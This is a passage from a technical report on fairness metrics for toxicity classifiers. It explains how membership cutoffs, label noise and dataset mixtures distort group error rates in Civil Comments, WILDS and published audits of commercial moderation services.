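Small changes in the code can alter what the score measures. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 75 past competitions for testing how well AI agents do machine learning work, recalculates the Jigsaw score in its *grade.py* script. The script first converts every submitted score to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. An AUC on such values is the average of two accuracies, which for BPSN are the share of toxic background comments that the classifier flags and the share of acceptable subgroup comments that it does not flag. In the table at the start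 of this section, BPSN AUC goes from 0.78 to 0.83 with a threshold of 0.5, and it would fall to 0.50 with a threshold of 0.75. The conversion makes the score depend on a decision threshold again, which the AUCs were designed to avoid.

### Worst-group accuracy in CivilComments-WILDS

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets for testing whether models still work when the data changes. Its version of Civil Comments replaces the competition score with the model's lowest accuracy on any group. The benchmark uses eight identities and assigns a comment to an identity if a majority of annotators chose that identity. It splits each identity's comments into toxic and acceptable, which makes 16 overlapping groups. The split matters because a model could have equal overall accuracy on two identities while over-moderating one and under-moderating the other.

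A standard model classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly but had a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%, averaged over five training runs. Most of the comments are acceptable, so a model can miss many toxic ones and still have a high average. Giving toxic and acceptable comments equal weight in training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered the average to 89.8%. A related method, which trains the model on whichever kind it currently handles worse, reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. The table gives that model's accuracies as error rates.

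| Comments that mention | False positive rate | False negative rate | Acceptable test comments | Toxic test comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 27.8% | 20.4% | 3,335 | 1,537 |
| White people | 26.6% | 21.2% | 5,723 | 2,246 |
| LGBTQ people | 24.0% | 26.3% | 3,210 | 1,216 |
| Muslims | 19.3% | 27.9% | 5,355 | 1,627 |
| Other religions | 12.6% | 28.0% | 2,980 | 520 |
| Men | 11.6% | 24.9% | 12,092 | 2,203 |
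| Women | 10.0% | 26.3% | 14,179 | 2,270 |
| Christians | 7.4% | 30.8% | 12,101 | 1,260 |

The model wrongly flagged acceptable comments that mention Black people almost four times as often as those that mention Christians. But its error rate was highest on toxic comments that mention Christians, which largely determine its worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. Halving the false positives for Black people, with no other change, would have left that figure about the same. The benchmark gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives, which *WILDS* acknowledges may not suit a real moderation system.

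The benchmark uses worst-group accuracy for simplicity, and because Subgroup AUC can mislead by assuming that a site could set a separate threshold for each group. For example, the first Perspective model had a Subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay", but a site would benefit from this only if it applied a higher threshold to comments containing the word. This is a good argument against using Subgroup AUC alone, but not against the whole competition score, because BPSN and BNSP AUC detect when a group's scores are shifted relative to those of other comments.

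The designers also merged identities so that every group had at least 500 test comments. "Other religions" combines Jewish people, Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and followers of any remaining religion. Borkan and colleagues had found that comments mentioning Jewish people were among the most affected by bias, and the merged group could hide that bias. Chance still affects the results after merging. The standard model's accuracy on the 520 toxic comments about other religions was 57.4%, with a margin of about four points either way from sample size alone. Because the score is the lowest of 16 uncertain estimates, it will also tend to be somewhat lower than the model's true worst accuracy.

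### The cutoffs that remain

The metrics that Borkan and colleagues call "threshold agnostic" don't depend on a decision threshold, but they do depend on two cutoffs that sort the comments before any AUC is calculated. One is the share of annotators at which a comment counts as toxic, and the other is the membership cutoff. The MLE-bench script sets both at 0.5, and moving either one can change the metrics.

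The decision threshold still matters in practice, even though these metrics leave it out. Borkan and colleagues note that their metrics describe the scores as a whole and that results can differ from one threshold to another. A site that wants to know how many acceptable comments about Muslims it will delete needs the false positive rate for that group at its own threshold.

All the metrics in this section also assume that the labels are correct, as Borkan and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to rely less on this assumption by testing on template sentences as well as real comments, and by collecting many ratings for the real comments. But the real comments had only about six identity ratings on average, and these formulas weight a comment in the wrong subgroup the same as one in the right subgroup.

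## How the membership cutoff changes group results

Raising the membership cutoff usually leaves fewer comments in a subgroup, but a larger share of them target the group. With fewer comments, the group's error rate is less certain. Including comments that don't target the group shifts its error rate towards the rate for everyone else, and collecting more comments doesn't correct the shift.

In this section, error rates are false positive rates and counts refer to acceptable comments, except where noted. Suppose a subgroup has n comments. The share that really belong there is the purity, so purity × n comments are about the group, and the classifier wrongly flags them at the group's true rate. It flags the other (1 − purity) × n at the rate for other comments. Adding the two and dividing by n gives the mixing formula:

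observed rate = purity × group's true rate + (1 − purity) × rate for other comments

### A loose cutoff and a strict one

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of the acceptable comments about group A and 5% of all other acceptable comments. A loose cutoff selects 1,000 acceptable comments, 600 of them about A. The classifier flags 120 of those 600 and 20 of the other 400, so the observed rate is 140 / 1,000, or 14%. A strict cutoff selects only 100, 95 of them about A, so the observed rate is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 19%.

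| Cutoff | Comments | Purity | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,000 | 60% | 14% | 12% to 16% |
| Strict | 100 | 95% | 19% | 12% to 27% |

The loose cutoff gives a narrower interval that excludes the true rate of 20%. With 100,000 comments of the same purity, that interval would narrow around 14%. The strict cutoff's interval includes the true rate, but it is so wide that it also includes 14%.

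The strict cutoff is better in this example because its estimate typically misses the true rate by about 4 percentage points, compared with 6 for the loose cutoff. But if A's true rate were 8%, the strict estimate would typically miss by 2.7 points and the loose one by 1.4, because mixing in other comments adds little error when their rate is similar. The best cutoff therefore depends on how much A's rate differs from that of the other comments, which the auditor doesn't yet know.

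*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) similarly finds that when an audit uses a model to guess people's groups, the error in the measured gap grows with both the true gap and the model's error rates. The paper advises trusting the measurement only if the model is accurate and the true gap is small. An auditor can check the model's accuracy by relabelling some comments, but won't know the true gap in advance.

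### How two groups can change places

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 16% of acceptable comments about group B, so it treats B better than A. People usually refer to B by a name with no other meaning, so the loose cutoff gives a subgroup with 95% purity. B's observed rate is 0.95 × 16% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 15%, compared with 14% for A, so B appears to be treated worse. With 1,000 comments in each subgroup, B's observed rate would be higher than A's in about 82% of samples, and more often in larger samples.

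The order of the groups' measured rates depends on how far each group's true rate exceeds the rate for other comments, multiplied by the group's purity. This comes to 15 points × 0.60 = 9 points for A and 11 points × 0.95 ≈ 10.5 points for B. With B's purity fixed, A would look better off than B if A's purity were below about 70%.

The same cutoff can produce subgroups of different purity because some groups are mentioned much less often than others. Among the 405,130 comments with identity labels in the training data, Borkan and colleagues counted 53,429 that mention women and 1,291 that mention heterosexual people. Suppose those counts are right, every comment has six raters, and each rater accidentally ticks a group's box on 1% of comments. About 6% of the comments that don't mention a group would then have at least one accidental tick for it. If one vote were enough for membership, about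 72% of the comments in the subgroup for women would actually mention women, but only about 5% of those in the subgroup for heterosexual people would mention heterosexual people.

Requiring three of the six votes would remove almost all accidental group labels, since three raters would rarely make the same mistake on the same comment by accident. It would not remove mistakes that raters share, such as taking an ambiguous "straight" or "black" to refer to people.

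### A strict cutoff changes what the subgroup contains

The mixing formula uses one true rate for the group, which is correct only if the comments that pass the cutoff are typical of all comments about the group. Strict cutoffs tend to select comments that name the group explicitly, because raters agree on those more often.

Suppose the data contain 900 acceptable comments about A, and two thirds of them name the group. The classifier wrongly flags 25% of the comments that name the group and 10% of those that don't, which averages to 20%. If 90% of the 95 comments about A that pass the strict cutoff name the group, the true rate for those 95 is 23.5%. Five comments that aren't about A also pass, which lowers the observed rate to 22.6%. This is still too high compared with the 20% for all comments about A, even though the subgroup is almost pure.

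Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the general formula for lenders, who often have no record of applicants' race and estimate it from where they live. Their formula has three terms, but it simplifies to two. For false positive rates it reads:

observed rate − true rate = (1 − purity) × (W − C) − share missed × (M − C)

C is the classifier's error rate on the comments the cutoff correctly includes, W is its error rate on those wrongly included, and M is its error rate on the group's comments that fall below the cutoff. In the example, C is 23.5%, W is 5% and M is 19.6%, and the cutoff misses 805 of the group's 900 comments. The wrongly included comments therefore lower the observed error rate by 0.9 points, while missing most of the indirect comments raises it by 3.5 points.

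Chen and colleagues tested several cutoffs on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The records included each applicant's race, so the researchers could compare estimated gaps with real ones. They used the racial mix of an applicant's census tract as the probability that the applicant belonged to each race. They assigned people to a race if the probability exceeded 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, and left out anyone below the cutoff for every race. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share left out from 6.5% to 63%.

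The cutoffs exaggerated the gaps in loan approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and stricter cutoffs exaggerated them more. Black applicants in mostly Black tracts had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere, so a strict cutoff selected Black applicants with unusually low approval rates. The lowest cutoff came closest to the true gaps, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating that as a general rule, because it depended on two opposite errors partly cancelling. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the method could overstate or understate the gap.

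These results show that a pure group isn't enough to measure a gap accurately if the members who are easiest to identify are treated differently from the rest. With comments, this is likely when the classifier reacts to identity words. The results don't establish that a strict cutoff exaggerates gaps in moderation.

Forming subgroups with a word list, such as Klu and Sethi's lexicon, is an extreme version of the same selection, because it leaves out comments that only imply the group.

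### Group comments in the background

Comments about a group that don't reach the cutoff usually end up in the background. This raises the background's error rate and makes the gap look smaller. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, give a formula that covers leakage in both directions:

observed gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

α is the share of comments in the subgroup that don't belong to the group (1 − purity), and β is the share of comments in the background that do. For a gap in false positive rates, both shares must be calculated from acceptable comments only. The formula also assumes that misplaced comments have the typical error rates of their true group.

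Suppose the data contain 10,000 acceptable comments, 900 of them about A. The loose cutoff puts 600 of those 900 in the subgroup, along with 400 other comments, so α is 40%. The remaining 300 are in the background of 9,000, so β is 3.3% and the background's rate rises from 5% to 5.5%. The observed gap is 14% − 5.5%, or 8.5 points, compared with a true gap of 15 points.

The strict cutoff leaves 805 comments about A in a background of 9,900, which raises β to 8.1% and the background's rate to 6.2%. An auditor can avoid this extra leakage by using a strict cutoff for the subgroup and limiting the background to comments that no rater linked to A. The comments in between belong to neither set, much like the mortgage applicants whom Chen and colleagues left out.

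Noise also makes a gap harder to detect, as Lamy and colleagues note. If the gap shrinks to 57% of its true size, as it does with the loose cutoff, an auditor needs roughly three times as many comments to distinguish it from zero with the same confidence. If labelling errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. A result of "no significant gap" is much less reassuring, because a real gap may have shrunk too much to detect.

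The background can also include comments that nobody labelled for identity, which make up about 78% of Civil Comments. Some of these may mention the group being measured, but for a small group this probably matters little. About 2.7% of the labelled comments mention gay or lesbian people, and the share among unlabelled comments is probably lower because of Jigsaw's preselection. Even at 2.7%, a true gap of 15 points would raise the background's rate by only 0.4 points. For women, who are mentioned in 13% of the labelled comments, the same gap would raise it by up to 2 points.

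Labelled comments also contain missed references to identity groups. Reyero Lobo and colleagues estimated the share for gender or sexual orientation at about 3%, close to the 3.3% in the example.

Comments that mention several groups also complicate group results. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which uses Civil Comments to test a statistical method, excludes comments labelled as both male and female from its gender comparison. This prevents double counting and avoids some cases where the abuse may concern the other gender. But it also removes comments that compare men and women, and a looser cutoff would remove more of them because more comments would have both labels. The study also keeps a separate set of comments that don't mention gender, which is a cleaner baseline than one that includes comments about the other gender.

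### When labelling errors follow the classifier's errors

In the examples so far, comments wrongly placed in the subgroup had the same error rate as ordinary comments. If their error rate differs, they can exaggerate a gap between the subgroup and ordinary comments as well as hide one. For example, raters could wrongly tick "Muslim" for comments about terrorism that never mention Muslims, and a classifier may wrongly flag many of those because the subject is violent. If it flags 30% of the wrongly included comments, the loose cutoff gives 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30%, or 24%, which is above the true rate of 20%. If the wrongly included comments are instead unusually mild and the classifier flags only 2% of them, the observed rate is about 13%.

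In an invented example from Chen and colleagues, a town has a rich neighbourhood where 70% of people belong to group a, and a poor one where 70% belong to group b. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would find approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of 40. The gap grows because the auditor counts the approved members of group b as group a, and the rejected members of group a as group b.

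Errors in the toxicity label can also distort the gap. Suppose 5% of the comments about A that raters labelled acceptable are really attacks, and the classifier correctly flags 80% of those. These flags count as false positives, which raises A's measured false positive rate from 20% to 23%. If raters miss fewer attacks in other comments, the measured gap is wider than the true one.

Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, calculated a limit on this kind of error. They studied audits that compare groups within a category, such as one topic or one toxicity label, when it is uncertain which comments belong to the category. If the category labels have at least 95% precision and recall in every group, the measured gap can be wrong by at most 10 points. In their simulations, errors came near the limit only when the researchers placed no restrictions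 on the simulated data. An error of 10 points would still be large next to a true gap of 15, and 95% is optimistic for toxicity labels given how often raters disagree.

Prost and colleagues assume that the group labels are correct, so their limit doesn't cover the membership cutoff. They note that separating the sources of error is harder when the group labels are also uncertain.

### The effect on AUC metrics

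AUC-based metrics also have this problem, because they average over pairs of comments and a wrongly placed comment affects every pair it is in. The effect is simplest for BPSN AUC, which compares acceptable comments in the subgroup with toxic comments in the background. If the background contains no subgroup comments, the observed value is purity × the true BPSN AUC + (1 − purity) × the AUC for background comments alone.

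Subgroup AUC has the subgroup on both sides, so it mixes all three of Borkan and colleagues' AUC metrics with the background's own AUC. If the purity p is the same for toxic and acceptable comments:

observed Subgroup AUC = p² × Subgroup AUC + p(1 − p) × (BPSN AUC + BNSP AUC) + (1 − p)² × background AUC

Bikkanur and Zorian's published results can be used to estimate the size of the effect. For comments that mention gay or lesbian people, their model trained on unfiltered comments had a Subgroup AUC of 0.861, the lowest of nine groups. Its BPSN AUC was 0.87, its BNSP AUC 0.973 and its overall AUC 0.970. If these are the true values and the overall AUC is close to the background's, the measured Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC would both be about 0.91 at 60% purity. With the other groups' figures unchanged, the group would move from last to fifth on Subgroup AUC, ahead of the Black, white, Muslim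 and Jewish groups.

The average equality gaps (AEGs) shrink by the same factor as the gap in Lamy and colleagues' formula. With 40% of the subgroup and 3.3% of the background misplaced, a negative AEG whose true value is 0.30 would be measured as 0.17. These results also depend on the misplaced comments having ordinary scores. If raters tend to link heated comments to a group, the metrics can move in the other direction.

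### Cutoffs in published studies

Nobody appears to have published group results for Civil Comments at several membership cutoffs. Existing studies each use one cutoff, and they also differ in models and test data, so comparing them doesn't show how the cutoff affects the results.

In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) used the loosest possible rule, counting a comment as mentioning an identity if any rater ticked any identity box. Under this rule, 226,234 of the 405,130 labelled comments in the training data mentioned an identity. Of these, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest. The classifiers they trained on the original data wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of acceptable comments that mentioned an identity and 1% to 2% of those that did not.

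Reichert and colleagues describe error rates as two to three times higher for identity comments, but they round the rates to whole percentages. A rate of 3% compared with 1% could mean a ratio anywhere from 1.7 to 7. A single accidental tick also puts a comment in the identity set, because the other set includes only comments for which every rater left every box empty. That other set is therefore about as free of identity comments as these labels allow, but the identity set probably contains many comments that mention no group. If those have ordinary error rates, the real ratio is higher than the reported one.

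| Study | When a comment counts | Smallest group reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reichert and colleagues | At least one rater chose an identity | No minimum, since all identities form one group |
| Duchêne and colleagues | Score above 0.5 for the identity | More than 500 test comments |
| *WILDS* | A majority of raters chose the identity | At least 500 toxic and 500 acceptable test comments |
| *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) | Score of at least 0.5 | 100 comments for each combination of identity and toxicity label |

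*Fisher-Glass Learning* shows that the practice has changed little since 2019. It reports results at a single cutoff and treats the labels as correct. Its model correctly classified only 44.0% of acceptable comments about Black people, the lowest accuracy for any group, compared with 60.1% of those about Muslims. That 16-point gap would probably remain despite a modest difference in purity.

### Minimum group sizes

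A minimum group size keeps auditors from reporting results that are mostly noise. For example, Borkan and colleagues' table of results on real comments includes only identities with more than 100 comments under 100 characters long.

A minimum of 100 comments per group is low. If a classifier wrongly flags 20% of 100 acceptable comments, the 95% interval is about ±8 percentage points, compared with about ±3.5 for 500 comments. A minimum on the total can also leave very few toxic comments. In a group of 100 comments, 28 of them toxic, a Subgroup AUC of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.98. This is a good reason to set separate minimums for toxic and acceptable comments, as *WILDS* does.

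In Borkan and colleagues' training data, 10,997 comments mention gay or lesbian people and 1,291 mention heterosexual people, so error rates can be measured less precisely for the second group. About 7,900 and 1,000 of these comments, respectively, are not toxic. If the classifier wrongly flagged 14% of the non-toxic comments in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend 0.8 percentage points either way for gay or lesbian people and 2.2 points for heterosexual people. The uncertainty is greater for missed toxic comments, since only about 290 of the comments mentioning heterosexual people are toxic. If the classifier missed 25% of them, the interval would extend about 5 points either way.

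Researchers who train on that data have to test on the rest of the release, which is much smaller. Duchêne and colleagues count 12,062 comments about gay or lesbian people and 1,432 about heterosexual people in the whole release. Removing the training data leaves 1,065 and 141 for testing, and only about 30 of the 141 are toxic. The minimum of 500 therefore excludes heterosexual people, so an audit with that rule can't compare them with gay or lesbian people.

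Psychiatric or mental illness has 511 comments in the test data used by Jain and colleagues, just above a minimum of 500, so a slightly stricter membership cutoff would probably remove the group. *WILDS* left the identity out for lack of data but noted that models seemed to do better on it than on other groups.

Setting a minimum subgroup size does not make subgroups purer, and it can favour the worse one. In the worked example, an auditor using a minimum of 500 would keep the loose subgroup, whose interval excludes the true rate, and drop the strict one, whose interval includes it. If the auditor instead lowered the membership cutoff until every group reached the minimum, rare groups would lose the most purity, and their results would move furthest towards the background's.

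### Checking results at several cutoffs

An auditor can find out how much the cutoff matters by repeating the analysis and relabelling a modest number of comments.

1. Choose the cutoffs before seeing any results, for example at least one vote, half the votes and three quarters of them. Use the same background each time, made up of labelled comments that no rater linked to the group.
2. For each cutoff, report the number of toxic and acceptable comments, the error rates and their confidence intervals. The strict subgroup is part of the loose one, so the estimates aren't independent. To compare them, draw many random samples from the comments with replacement and recalculate both rates each time.
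3. Relabel a random sample from each subgroup to estimate its purity. The people doing this should see the whole conversation, know the slang, and record whether each comment names the group or only implies it. Toxic and acceptable comments need separate samples because their purity may differ.
4. Correct each observed rate for purity and compare the corrected rates.

For false positives, the correction in step 4 is the mixing formula solved for the true rate:

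true rate = rate for other comments + (observed rate − rate for other comments) / purity

With the loose cutoff, this gives 5% + 9% / 0.6, or 20%. If the auditor relabels 100 comments to estimate purity and finds that 60 are about A, the interval for the corrected rate is about 16% to 24%. That is about half as wide as the strict cutoff's interval of 12% to 27%, so relabelling 100 comments in a large, impure subgroup can be more useful than switching to a small, pure one. The auditor should also check how often the classifier flags the comments that are not about A, because the correction is wrong if that rate is far from 5%.

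If the corrected rates agree across cutoffs, impurity probably explains most of the difference between the uncorrected ones. If they still rise with the cutoff, the stricter subgroups probably contain a larger share of comments that name the group, and the auditor can calculate separate rates for named and implied references. In the earlier example, where the classifier reacts to the name, the corrected rate at the strict cutoff is still 23.5% rather than 20%.

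If two groups change places between cutoffs even after correction, the data don't support ranking them.

Estimating the background's purity takes more work, because few of its comments are about the group. If 10 of 300 relabelled comments are about A, the interval for that share runs from about 2% to 6%. Varying the share across this wide range changes the background's rate in the example by less than one point, so most of the relabelling should go to the subgroup.

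Another option is to replace the cutoff with soft labels, which weight each comment by its targeting score. The group's rate is the total weight of wrongly flagged comments divided by the total weight of acceptable ones. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) argues for probabilities over cutoffs because they keep more information. Chen and colleagues found that weighting is biased only when comments with the same score have different error rates depending on whether they are really about the group. In the mortgage data, weighting understated the gaps that the cutoffs had overstated.

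*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) pairs the weighted estimate with a second estimate, which comes from fitting a straight line to the outcomes at each probability. The line's value at a probability of 1 is the group's rate, and its value at 0 is the rate for everyone else. Under certain conditions, the weighted gap is too small and the gap from the line is too large, so the true gap lies between them.

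The table applies each method to the 10,000 comments in the worked example, without the complication of comments that name the group. The assumed scores average 0.95 for the 100 comments above the strict cutoff and 0.56 for the other 900 in the loose subgroup, and are 0 for the rest.

| Method | Rate for group A | Rate for others | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 20.0% | 5.0% | 15.0 |
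| Loose cutoff | 14.0% | 5.5% | 8.5 |
| Strict cutoff, all other comments as background | 19.3% | 6.2% | 13.0 |
| Strict cutoff, comments in between left out | 19.3% | 5.5% | 13.8 |
| Weighting by score | 14.3% | 5.8% | 8.5 |
| Straight line | 19.7% | 5.5% | 14.2 |

Weighting does no better than the loose cutoff here, because the 395 comments in the middle range that aren't about A still count towards A's rate. The straight line comes closest to the true gap, although it would exaggerate the gap if the classifier reacted to the group's name.

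The true gap of 15 points lies just above the range of 8.5 to 14.2 because 300 comments about A have a score of 0. The bounds hold only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and the share of raters who link a comment to a group often isn't. An auditor with relabelled samples can replace each score with the share of similar comments found to be about A, which is about 3% for comments that no rater linked to the group. With those values, the line gives the correct gap of 15 points, while the weighted gap falls to 5.5.

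## How audits of moderation systems assign comments to groups

Auditors of commercial moderation services rarely collect new target labels. Some reuse the labels that come with a public dataset, some search texts for words on a list, and others write test sentences that name a group, so nobody has to judge which group a sentence is about. The choice of method can change which group a service appears to treat worst.

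### Nine groups and four ways to tag a text

Proebsting and colleagues audited Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt, and Llama Guard, a language model trained for moderation. They sorted texts from seven datasets into nine broad groups: men, women, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT, white, non-white and disability. A text could belong to several groups or to none. The tagging method depended on the dataset.

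| Texts | How a text got its group |
|---|---|
| Template sentences from Dixon and colleagues | The identity term in the template |
| 445,293 comments from Civil Comments | The answers of Jigsaw's raters |
| Posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, tweets, and OpenAI's own moderation test set | Matches with lists of identity words |
| Plot summaries of films and television episodes | Wikipedia and IMDb lists that link a film or show to a group |

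The audit measured over-moderation with its speech suppression ratio, in which 1 means parity with the whole dataset. On comments, tweets and templates, the worst-affected group was non-Christian for OpenAI's flags (2.19) and Google (1.20), white for Llama Guard (2.33) and Anthropic (1.97), and LGBT for Perspective (1.58). On plot summaries and OpenAI's test set, the worst-affected group was men for OpenAI's flags (5.05), Anthropic (2.96) and Perspective (1.22).

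Anthropic's ratio of 1.97 looks doubtful. The paper gives an overall false positive rate of 0.6 for Anthropic on the same texts, and no group's rate can exceed 1, so the ratio should be no higher than about 1.8, even allowing for rounding.

The main text doesn't say what share of raters had to label a Civil Comments comment as mentioning a group for the audit to include it in that group, but the cutoff seems to be about half. The audit has 1,428 comments about straight people, and Duchêne and colleagues counted 1,432 with a cutoff of 0.5. The audit's LGBT group has 12,063 comments, almost the same as the 12,062 that Duchêne and colleagues counted for gay or lesbian people alone. They also counted 2,759 comments that mention transgender people. Some comments mention both groups, but it is unlikely that all 2,759 do, so the LGBT group probably leaves out most comments that are only about transgender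 people.

### What the accuracy of a word list hides

Proebsting and colleagues built their word lists from slurs, slang and neutral terms on Wikipedia. They removed words that are common in other contexts, such as "black", but other ambiguous words remained. The list for Black people includes "shine" and "teapot", the one for women includes "Ann" and "gin", and the one for disability includes "depression" and "disorder".

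They checked the lists against the raters' labels in Civil Comments and reported accuracies of 93% to 99.8%, which they described as closely matching human judgement. But most comments don't mention any given group, so a tagger that never tagged anything would also be highly accurate. The table compares the reported accuracies with those of such a tagger, assuming that the reported figures cover all 445,293 comments. The last column estimates purity, also assuming that half of the lists' errors are missed references and half are wrong tags.

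| Group | Share of comments | Accuracy of word lists | Accuracy of never tagging | Estimated purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.3% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 69% |
| LGBT | 2.7% | 99% | 97.3% | 82% |
| Non-Christian | 7.0% | 98% | 93.0% | 86% |
| Disability | 1.2% | 98% | 98.8% | 19% |
| Christian | 10.0% | 96% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Women | 13.1% | 95% | 86.9% | 81% |
| White | 6.1% | 94% | 93.9% | 51% |
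| Non-white | 5.0% | 94% | 95.0% | 40% |
| Men | 10.9% | 93% | 89.1% | 68% |

The word lists for disability and non-white people are slightly less accurate than never tagging any comment. Their errors outnumber the comments that raters linked to those groups, so raters must have linked fewer than half of the tagged comments to the group, whatever the split between false tags and missed comments. The lists for religion, gender and LGBT people seem to work reasonably well. These estimates are rough because the published accuracies are rounded, and some apparent errors may be references that raters missed.

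By the mixing formula, a purity of 40% would shrink a gap between a group and other comments to well under half its size. But the word lists supplied at most 9% of any group's texts, and about 1% for disability. Most of the rest came from Jigsaw's raters and from templates, so the lists' weak accuracy for disability has little effect on that result.

### Which texts make up each group

Pooling the datasets causes a bigger problem because it gives each group a different mixture of texts. In the data on comments and tweets, short artificial sentences built from templates make up 55% of the texts about LGBT people, 68% of those about straight people and only 2% of those about women. A ratio for LGBT people therefore mainly reflects how a service handles template sentences, while a ratio for women mainly reflects how it handles news comments.

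The result for men may also come from the mixture of datasets. OpenAI's test set supplied 384 of the 784 texts about men in the data on plots and AI-related content, but only 400 of the 3,114 about women. That set contains sexual, violent and hateful material, and the word list for men includes several vulgar terms for male anatomy. Most of the texts about other groups are film and television summaries, which are milder. Men and non-Christians have the largest shares of texts from OpenAI's set, 49% and 22%, and also the highest ratios. A breakdown of the false positives by dataset could show whether the mixture explains the result. The published counts are not enough because they include texts that the services were right to flag, which the ratio leaves out.

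The film and television groups have unusual definitions. A film counts as being about women if it passes the Bechdel test, which requires two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man. The "straight" films are American romantic comedies that don't appear on Wikipedia's LGBT lists. The "white" films are set in European countries and don't appear on the lists for non-white groups. These rules suit the question Proebsting and colleagues set out to answer, which is whose stories a filter blocks. But a moderation service reads only the summary, which may not mention the group.

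The result for non-Christian religions depended heavily on which texts were tested. In a regression on all the acceptable texts, controlling for length and other groups, a non-Christian tag multiplied the odds of a wrong flag by about 3 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic and 5 for Llama Guard. On the template sentences alone, the ratios were 0.10, 0.85 and 0.71, so all three services flagged acceptable sentences naming those religions less often than the average template. The services may have been reacting more to what people discuss when they mention Muslims or Jewish people, such as war and politics, than to the names. OpenAI's low ratio may also be due to its service having been trained on similar templates.

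### Labels borrowed from datasets

The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues tested five services on eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. The services were Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Natural Language service, Amazon Comprehend and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. The audit took its target labels from its four datasets, which define a target in different ways: Civil Comments, HateXplain, Social Bias Frames and the largely machine-generated ToxiGen.

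The paper gives no membership cutoff for Civil Comments, so a reader can't tell whether it counts a comment as being about Muslims when 30% of raters linked it to them. The main table of group results covers Civil Comments, HateXplain and ToxiGen. It uses an older version of AUC from Dixon and colleagues, which mixes each group's comments with an equal number from the whole dataset. That metric changes with the share of toxic comments, but the audit mostly avoids this problem by balancing each group between toxic and acceptable comments.

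LGBTQIA+ people rank differently depending on the dataset. In the table below, a higher AUC means the service separates toxic from acceptable comments better.

| Service | Civil Comments: LGBTQIA+ | Civil Comments: other groups | HateXplain: LGBTQIA+ | HateXplain: other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 85% | 86–96% | 90% | 70–88% |
| Google | 60% | 45–73% | 83% | 31–82% |
| Microsoft | 60% | 58–73% | 75% | 72–81% |
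| OpenAI | 72% | 73–87% | 95% | 84–93% |
| Perspective | 86% | 87–98% | 89% | 76–90% |

Three of the five services have their lowest group AUC on comments about LGBTQIA+ people in Civil Comments, while three have their highest on comments about the same group in HateXplain. The target labels can explain only part of this reversal, because the posts also differ, with HateXplain collecting short posts from Twitter and Gab. Even so, an audit using only one of these datasets would have given the wrong impression of how consistently services handle comments about LGBTQIA+ people.

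Some groups are also small. The Civil Comments sample has 130 comments about Latino people, half of them acceptable, so a single wrong flag changes the group's false positive rate by 1.5 percentage points. The HateXplain sample sizes are unclear because the appendix lists 16,722 posts about women, while the caption of the group table gives a total of 1,748 for all groups. The whole dataset has only 20,148 posts.

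The most extreme result does not come from a small sample. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic. Of those 400 statements, 200 were acceptable, and the service flagged about 99% of them. No plausible error in the target labels could produce that rate. The service also flagged many acceptable statements across ToxiGen as a whole, but the overall rate was much lower, at 39%.

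Errors in the toxicity labels may matter more. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain and tried to explain each. They judged that 13% of Perspective's and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful, so some apparent over-moderation comes from labelling errors in the datasets. To reduce this problem when testing overall performance on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, they used only texts whose hate label every annotator had agreed on. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also leaves out the borderline comments on which moderators most need help.

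### Swapping one group's name for another

Hartmann and colleagues ran a second test that needs no target labels from annotators. They replaced the name of a marginalised group in a sentence with that of a dominant group and compared the two sentences' scores. For example, "Being gay is great" became "Being straight is great". They used 34 pairs of terms, 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain.

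In both sets of sentences, every service gave higher hate scores to those naming LGBTQIA+ people than to the altered versions. The word "gay" raised scores the most, by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". The differences for Latino and Asian people were small, and sentences naming Latino people often scored lower than the same sentences about white people.

Google's apparent bias against Muslims in the group results led the researchers to expect a large effect in the swap test, but replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" changed Google's scores little. The researchers suggest that Google's service may react to other words that appear in comments about Muslims. A site owner would care about both results, because a Muslim user whose acceptable comment is removed is harmed whichever word triggered the removal. A developer also needs to know which words triggered it, because training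 on sentences that name Muslims would do little to fix a reaction to the surrounding topic.

The test is harder to interpret when it uses real sentences. Of the 4,140 HateXplain sentences that name Muslims, 97% are toxic, which leaves about 120 acceptable ones. Only 45 sentences name Latino people and 31 name disabled people. Some swaps also change more than the name. Replacing "Latina" with "white woman" adds a word, and a post accusing Jewish people of running the government is much harder to recognise as a conspiracy theory when it is about Christians.

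### Sentences built around a known target

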